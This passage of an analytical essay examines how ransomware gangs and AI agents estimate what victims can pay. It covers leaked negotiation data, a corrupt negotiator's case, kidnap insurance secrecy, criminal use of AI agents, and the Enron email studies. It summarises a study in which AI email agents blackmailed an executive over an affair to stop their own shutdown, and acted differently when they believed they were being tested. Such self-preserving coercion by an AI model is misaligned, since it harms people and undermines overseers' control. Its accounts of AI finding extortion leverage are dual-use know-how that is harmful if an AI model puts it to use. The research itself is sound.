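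The 237 transcripts also contain signs that gangs used negotiations to find out what victims would pay. No victim got a discount in exchanges of ten messages or fewer, but 86% did in exchanges of more than 100, with a median discount of 66%. The gang LockBit 3.0 seldom lowered its demands. Its average discount was under 8%, and about 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20–40%, and 31–35% of their victims paid. If LockBit's opening prices had been close to the most its victims would pay, refusing to bargain should have lost it few payments. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the gangs differed in other ways and chats that go badly also tend to be short. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence in the Dutch cases that gangs were more willing to negotiate with high-revenue victims, and suggest that gangs may be unsure of a victim's revenue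 until talks begin.

The two explanations are compatible. A gang that is unsure of a victim's limit has good reason to pad its first demand, because it can easily lower the price later but would struggle to raise it. Normally a buyer who expects a seller to keep cutting the price will wait, but a company whose systems are down loses money every day it waits. Since the transcripts rarely show the most a victim would have paid, nobody can say how much of the average discount came from gangs not knowing their victims' limits and how much came from deliberate bargaining.

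Leaked chats probably make gangs look better informed than they were. The median discount covers only negotiations that ended in payment, so it excludes those in which the demand may have been furthest from what the victim would accept. The data also exclude victims who never replied and gangs whose chats never leaked. Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Analytics*, from the archive that supplied the 237 transcripts, now covers 278 negotiations, of which 27.7% ended in payment, and reports an average discount of 50.7%. These figures are close to NordStellar's, but the two collections probably overlap, so the agreement adds little evidence.

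### Insurance policies and the value of stolen files

An insurance policy is the clearest example of a document that could give a gang a minimum for its demand. It shows that an insurer has money available and has agreed, at least in principle, to spend it on extortion. Hack and Wu quote two chats in which the gang knew about the victim's cover. In one, it refused to go below the insured amount. In the other, it wrote, "We would never ask for such an amount if you did not have insurance." But the insurer can still refuse to pay, and the victim can falsely claim that it has. Tom Meurs, who works for the Dutch police, told Computer Weekly that criminals often search networks for insurance policies to help them set demands.

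Dutch data are consistent with this. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analyses 382 attacks from 2019 to 2022, using a statistical model that separates the decision to pay from the amount. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as similar victims without it. Victims whose data the attackers had copied paid about 4.4 times as much as those whose files were only locked. Ransoms also rose with revenue, but much less than proportionally, which fits Hack and Wu's finding about smaller firms.

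None of these three factors had a clear effect on whether a victim paid at all. Insured victims paid more often in the raw figures, 44% against 24%, but the difference disappeared once the model controlled for factors such as backups and outside help. Backups mattered far more. Only 11% of victims who could fully restore their files paid, compared with 27% of those who had no backups.

Gangs might have obtained the larger ransoms without reading the policies, because an insured company can afford more and haggling could lead to the same price. The 2025 study adds that companies that depend heavily on computers may be more likely to buy insurance. However, it also found that insured victims got smaller discounts, which is consistent with gangs knowing about the cover. Both studies rely heavily on police files, and Meurs et al. (2025) estimate that only about 40% of attacks on large and medium-sized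 Dutch companies are reported to the police.

Stolen files are harder to price than insurance cover. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023), in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, point out that there may be millions of files, often in a language the gang can't read, and that judging which ones are sensitive takes an insider's understanding. Language models help gangs translate the files and get through so many of them, and some gangs have since given the job to AI agents.

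Victims often can't tell whether intruders took anything, because intruders delete logs. The model therefore assumes that only the gang knows whether it has the files, and only the victim knows what they are worth. The gang can send evidence that it has them, such as a list of files. A gang that copied nothing can try to fake this evidence, usually at greater cost.

In one of the worked examples, a victim would lose 3 units by recovering without the key, and paying would add 1 unit in legal fees and similar costs to the ransom. Publication would do 4 units of damage if the victim's files were sensitive and 2 if they were not. A victim convinced of the theft will therefore pay up to 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 if its files are sensitive and 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 if they are not. If two thirds of victims have sensitive files, a gang averages 4 per victim whether it demands 4, which everyone pays, or 6, which two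 thirds pay. A gang that could tell which victims had sensitive files would charge each victim its limit and average 5.33.

In the example, the gang copies files in only half of its attacks, and in the rest it can charge just 2 for the key. With that and the small cost of proving a theft included, the gang's average takings fall from 3.62 to 2.95, or 18%, when it doesn't know the files' value. In two further examples, where victims can't tell whether the gang has their files, the greatest loss is 20% and 23%. The loss is smaller with other mixtures of victims, and in some cases it is zero. Meurs and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and their model allows only one demand, with no haggling. The results still suggest that a gang can profit without knowing what the stolen files are worth.

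### Why most victims now refuse

Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of victims in the company's cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36% two years earlier and the lowest rate it has recorded. The rate was 15% when attackers stole data without locking anything.

Other sources give very different payment rates because they count different victims. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose files the attackers had locked said they paid. Cyentia's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*, based on nearly 1,300 investigations by an incident-response company, found that only one victim in five chose not to pay. Coveware warns that its own cases are not a representative sample. The decline in payment is better supported than any particular rate. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites an estimate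 by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis that the rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025.

A few very large payments hide the decline. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the average payment nearly tripled to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Much of the rise in the average came from one group, Silent Ransom, which stole confidential records from prominent law firms. A gang can tell that publishing such records would do damage without reading much of them.

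Many victims now refuse for reasons unrelated to the amount, and even the best single demand often fails, so the refusals do not show that gangs priced most of their demands badly. Coveware attributes the falling payment rate largely to doubts about what a payment buys. When police took down LockBit's operation in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples and kept making threats. Victims who refuse because they expect this may well have the money, and a demand that matched their accounts perfectly would not change their minds.

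## The negotiator who told a ransomware gang what his clients would pay

The insider at DigitalMint was Angelo Martino, whose job was to bargain with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. From April 2023 he secretly helped one gang, BlackCat (also known as ALPHV), in its negotiations with five of his clients. He told it how much their insurance covered and what they were privately prepared to offer, and it gave him part of their ransoms. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, he pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy on 14 April 2026, and in July a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

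BlackCat had snapshot access to the records of at least three of these clients, and it still paid a person for information. Some of Martino's private messages to the gang are now public in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts that Martino and the prosecutors agreed the government could prove at trial.

BlackCat's administrators let other criminals, called affiliates, use their software in return for about 20% of each ransom. Victims negotiated in a chat window on BlackCat's system. Martino also had access to a second window that neither DigitalMint nor its clients could see. He could ask for a lower price in the first window as the client's representative and use the second to tell the gang how to respond.

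The five clients paid about $75.3 million in all. A nonprofit paid $26.8 million, a financial services company $25.7 million, a hospitality company nearly $16.5 million, a retailer $6.1 million and a medical company $213,000.

### The hospitality company's negotiation

The proffer describes only the hospitality company's talks in any detail. In September 2023, a BlackCat affiliate copied data from the company's servers and locked the servers. The demand seems to have been $17 million, because Martino, writing for the company, replied that paying that amount would put it out of business. He offered $1 million. He wrote that the company was losing money, that its loans were about to renew at double the interest rate, and that it had managed to buy only a limited amount of bitcoin before the banks closed.

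Any victim might say such things, so by Fearon's reasoning the gang should have learned nothing from them. But the gang also had Martino, who had already told it in the private window that the insurer was approving only small amounts and that it should keep rejecting the company's offers. He advised it to search the stolen data for the insurance policy and to mention the insurer by name in its next message. He wrote that he would pass on the most they were willing to pay "once i find out."

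The gang duly rejected the $1 million, told the company to contact its insurer, and claimed to know how much the company could pay. It probably knew less than it claimed. Martino's message refers to an earlier mention of the insurance policy, so the gang had apparently brought it up before, and it may have known how much the policy covered. But that was different from knowing the most the company would pay, which even Martino, who was working for the company, did not know yet.

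Martino later told the gang that the company could not manage without the key to its files, and he suggested threatening to delete the key. He also told them that the company wanted to keep raising its offer but its insurer was resisting, so the company did not have the authority to pay more.

The company eventually paid about $16,484,000, or 97% of $17 million. At the median discount of 57% in NordStellar's leaked negotiations, it would have paid about $7.3 million, though it might have settled well above or below that amount without Martino's interference.

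The messages quoted in the proffer don't give the company's maximum, so it is unclear when, or whether, the gang learned it. The gang may not have needed the figure, because once it knew that the company wanted to offer more and that the insurer's caution was keeping the offers low, it could reject each one with little fear of losing the payment. A gang without an informant can't tell whether its next refusal will make the victim give up on the talks.

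If $17 million was the opening demand, the gang probably chose it before Martino knew the company's limit. He would then have helped the gang hold that price, not set it. This somewhat supports the view that records are enough, because the gang, perhaps using revenue figures or the insurance policy, had picked a sum that the company and its insurer could raise. But it lacked a reason to be confident in that sum when the company offered $1 million.

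### The policy limit and the client's limit

Martino sold both the limit of a client's insurance policy and the most the client would pay. The two are easy to confuse because both are maximum sums.

The policy exists before the attack, and Martino evidently expected the hospitality company's to be among the stolen files.

A client may not decide the most it will pay until the crisis. That limit depends on which systems the staff can restore, how much money the company loses while they try, and what the insurer will approve. The hospitality company and its insurer were still arguing about the limit during the talks, so no file copied before the talks could have contained it.

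Suppose a policy covers ransoms of up to $20 million. On Monday the insurer approves $2 million. By Friday the staff have failed to restore the booking system, and the insurer agrees to $12 million. A gang that has read the policy knows the limit all week, but a demand for $10 million would fail on Monday and succeed on Friday, and one for $15 million would fail on both days.

An AI with only the stolen files could try to predict Friday's figure. It might do better than a gang, particularly if it had seen how the same insurer behaved in other cases. But it would be predicting the outcome of a dispute between two organizations from the files of one, and both organizations may lack facts that help decide it, such as whether the booking system can be restored.

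With live access to the parties' messages, the gang could have learned much of what Martino told it. According to *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* (Thaler, 2026), DigitalMint says it already required the client, the client's lawyers and the insurer to approve everything its negotiators sent. People in several organizations therefore had to discuss each offer, and unless they did so by telephone, an intruder who could still read any one party's messages might have followed the whole discussion.

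Thaler also points out that incident response firms, which insurers often appoint, can see during the talks what victims are able to pay. So the best evidence of a target's limit may be on the systems of an outside firm that advises many others. DigitalMint has since moved all its negotiations to a cloud-based platform that logs everything, and one of its founders oversees each case. These changes make it harder for a negotiator to deceive clients. They also put a fuller record of clients' positions in one place, where an AI that gained access could learn them without bribing anyone.

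### How much the case can prove

The gang's payments to Martino suggest that the stolen files lacked the information it wanted. But it may have paid him partly to avoid searching the files itself. He had to advise it to look for the insurance policy, which fits Hack and Wu's suspicion that gangs do not read victims' finances closely. An AI that read every file would have relied on him less for policy limits, but the files would not have contained the decisions that clients made later.

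Besides giving the gang information, Martino wrote his clients' offers. Prosecutors called him a "double agent" in a memo quoted in CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. A client whose own negotiator profits from a high ransom may overpay even if the gang learns nothing new. Nobody can separate this effect from the effect of his disclosures, or knows what the five clients would have paid with an honest negotiator.

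Martino's five clients paid large ransoms. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* cites an analysis by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, that counted about $395.3 million in ransoms paid to BlackCat, a gang with more than 1,000 victims. The five clients paid the equivalent of 19% of that total, but they may simply have been richer or better insured than most victims.

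Attacks that Martino carried out himself offer a rough comparison. In 2023 he and two other men from the incident response industry used BlackCat's software against five companies that were not DigitalMint clients. The proffer mentions no informant in those cases. Although the attackers knew the ransomware business from the victims' side, only one of the five companies paid, a medical device company that sent about $1.27 million. The four that paid nothing included a drone maker that refused a demand for $300,000 and a doctor's office that refused one for $5 million.

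By contrast, all five clients Martino betrayed paid. But companies that hire a ransom negotiator are often already considering payment. Martino also earned his share only when a client paid, so prosecutors may have had less reason to list any who refused. The comparison is weak evidence that inside information explains the difference, because there are only five cases on each side and the victims are so different.

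The court record also lacks a list of the files the gang held, and the parties state that they left out some facts they know. Thaler notes that the charging document omits the original demands on the five clients. Without those, it is impossible to tell whether the other four also paid close to the asking price.

### Why kidnap insurance is secret

Insurers who cover kidnapping have long assumed that criminals will demand more if they know what a target can pay. Companies buy this insurance for staff who work in dangerous places, and it covers ransoms and expert negotiators. The staff usually don't know they are insured, so they can't reveal the policy if they are taken hostage, even under threat. The economist Anja Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, a summary of her book *Kidnap*, explains that insurers also want hostages to keep their employers out of the negotiation.

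The secrecy rule is old, and insurers enforce it. In 1988 an insurance executive explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Kidnap Policies Bring Insurers King's Ransoms* that a policy might cover a company's entire workforce while only a few top executives and lawyers knew about it. Standard American policy forms have had a confidentiality provision since 2002, according to Harrington's *In confidence but how strict*, and a customer who reveals the policy may lose coverage. Banker & Tradesman's *Foreign ransoms spur insurance niche* reports that Liberty Mutual expects to learn of a breach from the kidnapper, who is likely to mention the policy during the talks.

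Keeping the policy secret is part of a wider effort to control what kidnappers believe. Shortland writes that it is best for a relatively poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, to lead the negotiation, unless the kidnappers already know the hostage's finances. The negotiators never raise an offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would then repeat the threat to see whether more money followed. The kidnappers keep demanding more until the extra money no longer covers the cost of holding the hostage, a process people in the trade call "wringing the towel dry." The negotiators try to bring them to that point early.

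For many years, Shortland reports, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. A foreign employer could presumably have paid much more, but the pirates settled for the going rate. They would have asked for more if they had heard of an unusually large ransom, so negotiators regarded overpaying as a danger to everyone else. Victims also say little afterwards, and Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* adds that this silence leaves even insurers outside Lloyd's of London without the information to price kidnap policies correctly.

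Insurers also want secrecy to avoid attracting kidnappers, so their rules show that they think this information is worth money to a criminal, but not how much it adds to a ransom. Liberty Mutual's remark also implies that the secret sometimes gets out.

Ransomware victims have found it harder to keep such secrets. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland co-wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reports that kidnap insurers kept ransoms down by taking control of negotiations, while cyber insurers had not even agreed on good practice. Specialists from both fields told the researchers that the two crimes were too different for insurers of one to copy the methods used for the other. One difference is that a ransomware gang searches the company's files, where somebody has probably saved the insurance policy, while a kidnapper questions a hostage, whom the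 employer need not have told about it.

An AI could get around some of the secrecy in kidnap insurance too. Insurers, brokers and a few executives must keep copies of each policy, and a broker's files might list hundreds of insured companies. The AI could learn from those files how much cover each company had, but not what the company's negotiators would offer in the second week of a kidnapping, because that would depend on what happened in the first week.

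## AI agents that read stolen files and proposed a ransom

Martino had to advise BlackCat to look for an insurance policy in files it already held. Since 2025, some criminals have had AI agents read stolen files and suggest how much to demand. These agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Only a few of these cases are public, and most of the evidence comes from security companies and from Anthropic, whose model the criminals were using.

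### Demands on seventeen organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from multiple organizations in about a month. Anthropic believes there were at least 17 victims, and they included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it.

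Claude analysed the stolen financial records and worked out a demand for each victim. Anthropic says the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, but elsewhere in the same report it says some exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic published simulated examples of Claude's output with the figures removed. One is a "profit plan" that lists an organization's budget, cash holdings, investments and endowment, then its salaries and donors. The plan compares several ways of making money from the data and estimates the chance that a direct ransom demand would succeed. Hack and Wu suspected that human gangs rarely studied their victims' finances this closely.

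A list of assets can still overstate what a target can pay. Donors often restrict how a charity may spend its endowment, and the cash in its account may be needed for next month's wages. Because the figures were removed, readers can't tell whether Claude allowed for these limits. The deadlines were 48 to 72 hours, and a public body with ample money in its budget might still be unable to get a secret payment approved in that time.

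Anthropic writes that Claude calculated "optimal" ransoms, but it mentions no payments, refusals or counter-offers. Some victims may have paid without Anthropic knowing, because it would see a victim's reply only if the criminal showed it to Claude. Without outcomes, nobody can say whether the demands were close to what the victims would have paid.

### The Israeli company that could afford $500,000

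In a case made public in November 2026, an AI agent estimated what a company could pay and interpreted its reply. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), which relays a report by the television station Channel 12, Russian hackers copied about half a million files from a major Israeli company, including financial reports, bank account details and personal information about senior executives. The hackers asked the agent to assess the company's finances and estimate how much they could demand. It estimated that the company could afford about $500,000, and they demanded that amount.

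Researchers at the Israeli firm Gambit Security uncovered the incident, but the details come from press accounts, which differ. NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) reports the same demand but attributes the attack to a single hacker.

The agent had estimated how much the company could raise, and the hackers demanded that amount. Even if the estimate was exactly right, the company might have been willing to pay much less. If the most it would pay was equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $500,000, a single demand of $250,000 would have had the highest expected payment, and a demand for the full $500,000 would almost never have succeeded. The hackers may have meant $500,000 only as an opening price.

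The company's representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to that. He said he was willing to negotiate, and that experts had told the company attacks like this typically cost $60,000 to $80,000. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which concluded that the company was open to negotiation, as the representative had already said. The agent reportedly advised the hackers on how to present the payment, and Israel National News does not mention a revised figure.

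It was harder to judge how much of the reply to believe. By Fearon's reasoning, a company ready to pay $500,000 would also have quoted a low figure and blamed the manager. The agent could have checked the supposed going rate against public data. That rate, $60,000 to $80,000, was about half of Coveware's median payment for the second quarter of 2026, although the median covers very different victims. The stolen files might have shown whether the manager could approve such a payment alone, but probably not how the manager reacted to the demand.

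Israel National News does not report whether the company paid. A payment would be a weak test of the estimate because it would show only that the company could afford at least that amount. A company that paid $500,000 might have been able to pay $5 million, and one that settled for $80,000 might still have been able to afford the full demand. The best check would be the company's own view of its limit, which it has good reason to keep private.

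The hackers' full exchange with the agent would at least show how it reached its ransom figure. Ynet's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* reports that, in another case, Gambit read 28 chat sessions between hackers and an AI agent because the hackers' gang, Aur0ra, had accidentally left a server exposed to the internet. Criminals who make this kind of mistake may not be typical of those who use AI.

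### FulcrumSec and the value of stolen data

FulcrumSec, a group that appeared in autumn 2025, steals data without locking its victims' systems. The available accounts suggest it uses AI mainly to understand what it has stolen, and they mention no analysis of what its victims can afford.

GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes FulcrumSec's negotiations with an unnamed victim whose customer database was very complex. The gang could soon explain how to link records from different parts of the database to the same person. GuidePoint thinks this would have taken inside knowledge, long study or AI, and it infers from the gang's speed and precise English that they used a language model to do it.

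According to GuidePoint, gangs commonly set their demands using market data from business directories such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. FulcrumSec instead justified its price by describing exactly what it held, which GuidePoint says gave it little incentive to lower the price. GuidePoint does not give the price or say whether the victim paid.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Gambit also found a suspected ransomware operator asking Claude which of a victim's databases mattered most. Claude picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. That answer would help the operator find leverage, but it doesn't indicate what the victim could pay.

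FulcrumSec's best-known target is Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The group claimed to have taken 700,717 files and demanded $25 million. According to *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026), the group told the blog DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed Novo Nordisk's private AI models, which were among the stolen files. The group believed the stolen data could save competitors three to five years of development. Uren does not say that the agents read all the files, and only implies that their analysis influenced the size of the demand.

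The value of data to a competitor differs from what the victim can pay, and also from what the victim would lose if the data came out. Let *C* be the most the victim can raise, *L* the loss it expects if it refuses, and *q* the share of that loss it thinks paying would prevent. The most it would pay is

min(*C*, *qL*).

Suppose a company can raise $50 million and expects publication to cost it $40 million. If it is sure paying would prevent the whole loss, it will pay up to $40 million. If it thinks paying would prevent only a quarter of the loss, it will pay at most $10 million. The data's value to a competitor matters only if the victim expects a competitor to obtain and use the data, because that expectation raises *L*. The Israeli agent was estimating *C*, while FulcrumSec's analysis was closer to an estimate of *L*.

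Novo Nordisk earns billions of dollars a year and could certainly have raised the $25 million ransom. According to Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US25m ransom*, FulcrumSec said that the company answered its messages until it publicly disclosed the breach on 11 June 2026, then stopped replying. The group concluded that Novo Nordisk had been stalling while it prepared the announcement. The company then reportedly refused to pay, and FulcrumSec published 264 gigabytes of data.

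If FulcrumSec was right about the stalling, a victim can negotiate without intending to pay. The Israeli company may also have been willing to talk without intending to pay. Public disclosure also lowered *q* for Novo Nordisk, since paying could no longer keep the breach secret. FulcrumSec could have learned a great deal about Novo Nordisk's drugs from the stolen files, but the company seems to have decided how to handle the demand only after receiving it.

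FulcrumSec also had trouble judging what it had stolen. It admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and that it would need time to consult enough experts. The AI agents' analysis had evidently not solved this problem, although the group remained confident that competitors would want the models.

Its attempts to sell the data are another reason for doubt. After the refusal, FulcrumSec said it was exploring private sales of some of the data, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports that the group later released what it described as 30 AI models and 70 datasets. A group with a buyer willing to pay millions for exclusive use of the models would probably not have given them away. But it may have wanted to show future victims that it carries out its threats.

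Another extortioner demanded $50 million from Novo Nordisk at about the same time, over a smaller set of stolen files that may have been more sensitive. The company reportedly refused that demand too. It paid neither extortioner, although it could have afforded both demands.

Much of this account comes from FulcrumSec, which benefits if its data seems valuable and its analysis impressive. Reuters could not immediately verify the data. Novo Nordisk confirmed that someone had accessed a limited number of its systems and said it knew of claims that its data was online.

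### Break-ins that brought in little or no money

Other attackers have used AI to get into networks but struggled to make money from the access. Uren mentions a hacker who used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and another in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies. Uren does not explain why they struggled, so the cases are not evidence that either hacker misjudged what the victims could pay.

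In the operation that the security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer, an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a victim's server and left a ransom note (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The agent also deleted entire databases. In a code comment, it claimed that it had already copied them to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

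The ransom might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a well-known example from developers' documentation, but it also works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the attacker controlled it.

Because paying would have prevented none of the loss, *q* was zero. A victim who understood this would have paid nothing, so even a perfect estimate of its finances would have been useless. Clark does not describe the agent studying the victim's accounts or give a figure for the ransom. The agent did label some databases "High-ROI," meaning it expected a high return on them, and then deleted them.

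In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the operation, and that Sysdig had not yet seen attacks on anyone else. The Decoder's *JadePuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that nobody outside Sysdig had confirmed the case, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. A better model or a more attentive operator could also easily avoid losing the key. JadePuffer is therefore poor evidence about how well an AI could choose a demand.

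### Cheaper reading without proof of better prices

These cases show that AI has greatly reduced the work of reading stolen records. One criminal obtained tailored financial analyses of victims in several sectors within about a month. According to Uren, FulcrumSec claimed that it had ChatGPT summarize data stolen from the technology company Avnet and charged the work to Avnet's OpenAI account.

Cheaper reading of stolen files can make many more victims profitable to threaten, even if it does not make estimates of their limits more accurate. When a victim's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, the best single demand brings in a quarter of that maximum on average. If a person's time to study each victim costs $20,000, the work is profitable only when the maximum is above $80,000. If an AI does the same work for $200, the threshold falls to $800.

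Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, similarly argues that AI lowers attackers' costs for cyberattacks in general while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged," which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. It also found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and making money from what they stole. One Russian-speaking attacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of a victim's data, through extortion or sale. Anthropic does not say how the attacker arrived at that range or whether anyone paid.

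There is no good evidence that AI estimates are more accurate than those of human gangs. A fair test would compare demands set with and without AI for many similar victims, including those who refused to pay, but nobody has published one. No outcome is public for the victims whose accounts Claude analysed in 2025 or for the Israeli company. Payment rates have fallen as these tools have spread, but victims have other reasons to refuse.

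Such a test would be difficult because each observer sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can read a criminal's requests to Claude but usually has to learn from someone else how the victim responded. GuidePoint works with victims and can follow the negotiations, but has to infer what the AI did. Gambit could read Aur0ra's chats only because the gang left a server exposed.

These companies also choose which cases to publish. GuidePoint, Gambit and Sysdig sell protection against attacks, and Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant about misuse of its models. Anthropic does state that its 2026 cases are the most notable it found and are not typical. GuidePoint plays down the novelty of criminal AI and says criminals mostly use it to save labour, so its account is harder to dismiss as marketing.

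Even if gangs that used AI did collect larger ransoms, the reason might be more convincing threats rather than better estimates of what victims can pay. GuidePoint believes that another gang, DragonForce, uses language models to make its threats more plausible. DragonForce has claimed to have lawyers on staff, which GuidePoint considers almost certainly false.

However, the criminals in these cases were not using the best models now available. The ransomware operator who asked about databases used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. A better model might detect that an endowment was restricted, or that a company's cash was already committed. Researchers can see more directly what a model can infer from an organization's files by testing it on archives of company email, where they can check its answers.

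## What company email and chat contain, and what is kept out of them

The best-known public archive of company email comes from Enron, an American energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The archive holds about half a million messages that 150 employees sent or received. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure what a criminal with a language model could learn from stolen email.

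### Secrets in the Enron archive

The researchers first searched the archive for passwords. A "data loss prevention" tool, the kind companies already use to scan text for confidential data, found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found about twice as many, more than 600, and above 95% of the items it flagged were passwords.

The gap was wider in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the older tool's count fell from over 300 to 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The language model's count varied by no more than 6%.

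Many secrets, unlike passwords, have no recognizable form, so Carlini and colleagues sorted the messages by employee and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to describe everyone each employee was emailing. In one trader's mail, it identified his wife, with whom he discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he was having an affair. The model had not been asked about affairs and had to combine hints from many messages to find this one. Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee, and prices have fallen since.

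They also had a model listen to 680 recordings of business calls and meetings, averaging about two minutes each. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, the callers agree that a power plant's staff should invent a reason to shut it down that night.

An extortioner could learn more from that call than from the affair. Besides evidence of a crime, the call contains facts about the plant's capacity, namely that it could stop at a few hours' notice and that an electrician happened to be on shift. Hayek thought no central office could collect passing details like these, but they survive here because somebody recorded the call.

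The researchers were looking for leverage, though, and did not ask what the trader could afford or what Enron could deliver. Enron had inflated its profits and hidden its debts, so an extortioner who based a demand on its accounts in early 2001 would have thought the company much richer than it was.

The results may also overstate the models' ability. The emails have been public for more than 20 years, so the models had probably seen some of them in training, along with a great deal of writing about Enron. Carlini and colleagues warn that people now email passwords much less often. One affair found in 150 mailboxes does not show how often a model would miss an affair or report one that never happened. When Carlini and colleagues had another model search a million random web images for sensitive financial information, it flagged 210, of which only 12 were what they wanted. Most of the rest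 were harmless pictures such as stock photographs. A search for something rare can produce mostly false alarms even when the model seldom misjudges an item.

Carlini and colleagues answer that a criminal loses little to a model's mistakes, because if they make one attempt in ten fail, the takings drop by only a tenth. That is true for a gang with thousands of victims, but not for an AI that depends on a single port.

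### A blackmail test with the facts planted

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at a fictional company. The emails each model read showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models rarely did so.

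Anthropic has since reported that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this test. The models may have improved partly because they recognize the test. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

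These rates measure how ready a model is to blackmail someone. The model had very little to find out, because the researchers planted both decisive facts in a small mailbox. They acknowledge that putting so much important information close together may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option. The demand was also easy to choose. The model wanted the executive to cancel a shutdown that he had ordered himself, so it had no reason to doubt his ability or authority to do so, unlike an AI threatening the port's director. The only uncertainty was whether he would agree, which the test did not cover because it ended with the threat.

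### A ransom with the wrong exchange rate

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype whose language model also writes the ransom demand. The researchers planted ten sensitive files among a few hundred others on each of three kinds of machine and tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. The larger model identified 83% of the sensitive files on a home computer, 78% on a company server and 48% on an industrial controller.

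Raz and colleagues suggest that private data on the first two machines is obviously sensitive, while a controller's configuration file may matter only because the equipment won't run properly without it. A model may have to read such a file and reason about its contents to recognize that it matters. If that explanation is correct, these models were better at finding what would embarrass a person than at finding what an operation depends on, which is what an extortioner who wants goods or services needs to know.

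The paper's only sample demand is addressed to a fictional home user called Jane. It is for 0.75 bitcoin, described as about $25,000 at current rates, or about $33,000 per bitcoin. When the paper appeared in August 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $100,000, so 0.75 bitcoin was worth over $75,000. The price had last been near $33,000 in October 2023, and the model had probably learned that price in training. Jane might have been able to raise $25,000 but not $75,000, and the demand leaves it unclear which she would have to pay.

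Neither figure seems to be based on her means. The note mentions her bank statements, mortgage agreement and household budget, which anyone would use to estimate what she could afford, but it does not connect the sum to any of them. The program has separate steps for finding sensitive files, extracting their contents, choosing an attack and writing the note, but none for estimating what the victim can pay. The model most likely chose a figure that sounded like a ransom.

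The note also says Jane's files are locked, although in the tests on home computers both models always chose to copy files instead. Raz and colleagues still count every note as a success because they judged the notes on whether they were coherent and personal. They did not study negotiation or payment. The exchange-rate error is less telling than the missing step, since a stronger model with internet access would easily get the rate right.

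These three experiments are good evidence that models can find leverage, but almost no evidence about whether models can judge what a target can deliver or who would have to agree, because none of them tested that. Researchers could test it with the Enron archive by giving a model every message up to a certain date, asking how much cash a division could release within a week or whose approval a deal still lacked, and checking the answers against later messages. A less famous company would be better, since a model might have learned in training what happened at Enron.

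### Business talk on private phones

Even that test would cover only what people wrote on the company's own systems. Some of the best evidence about what they leave out comes from American finance, where the law requires firms to keep their business messages and regulators check whether they do.

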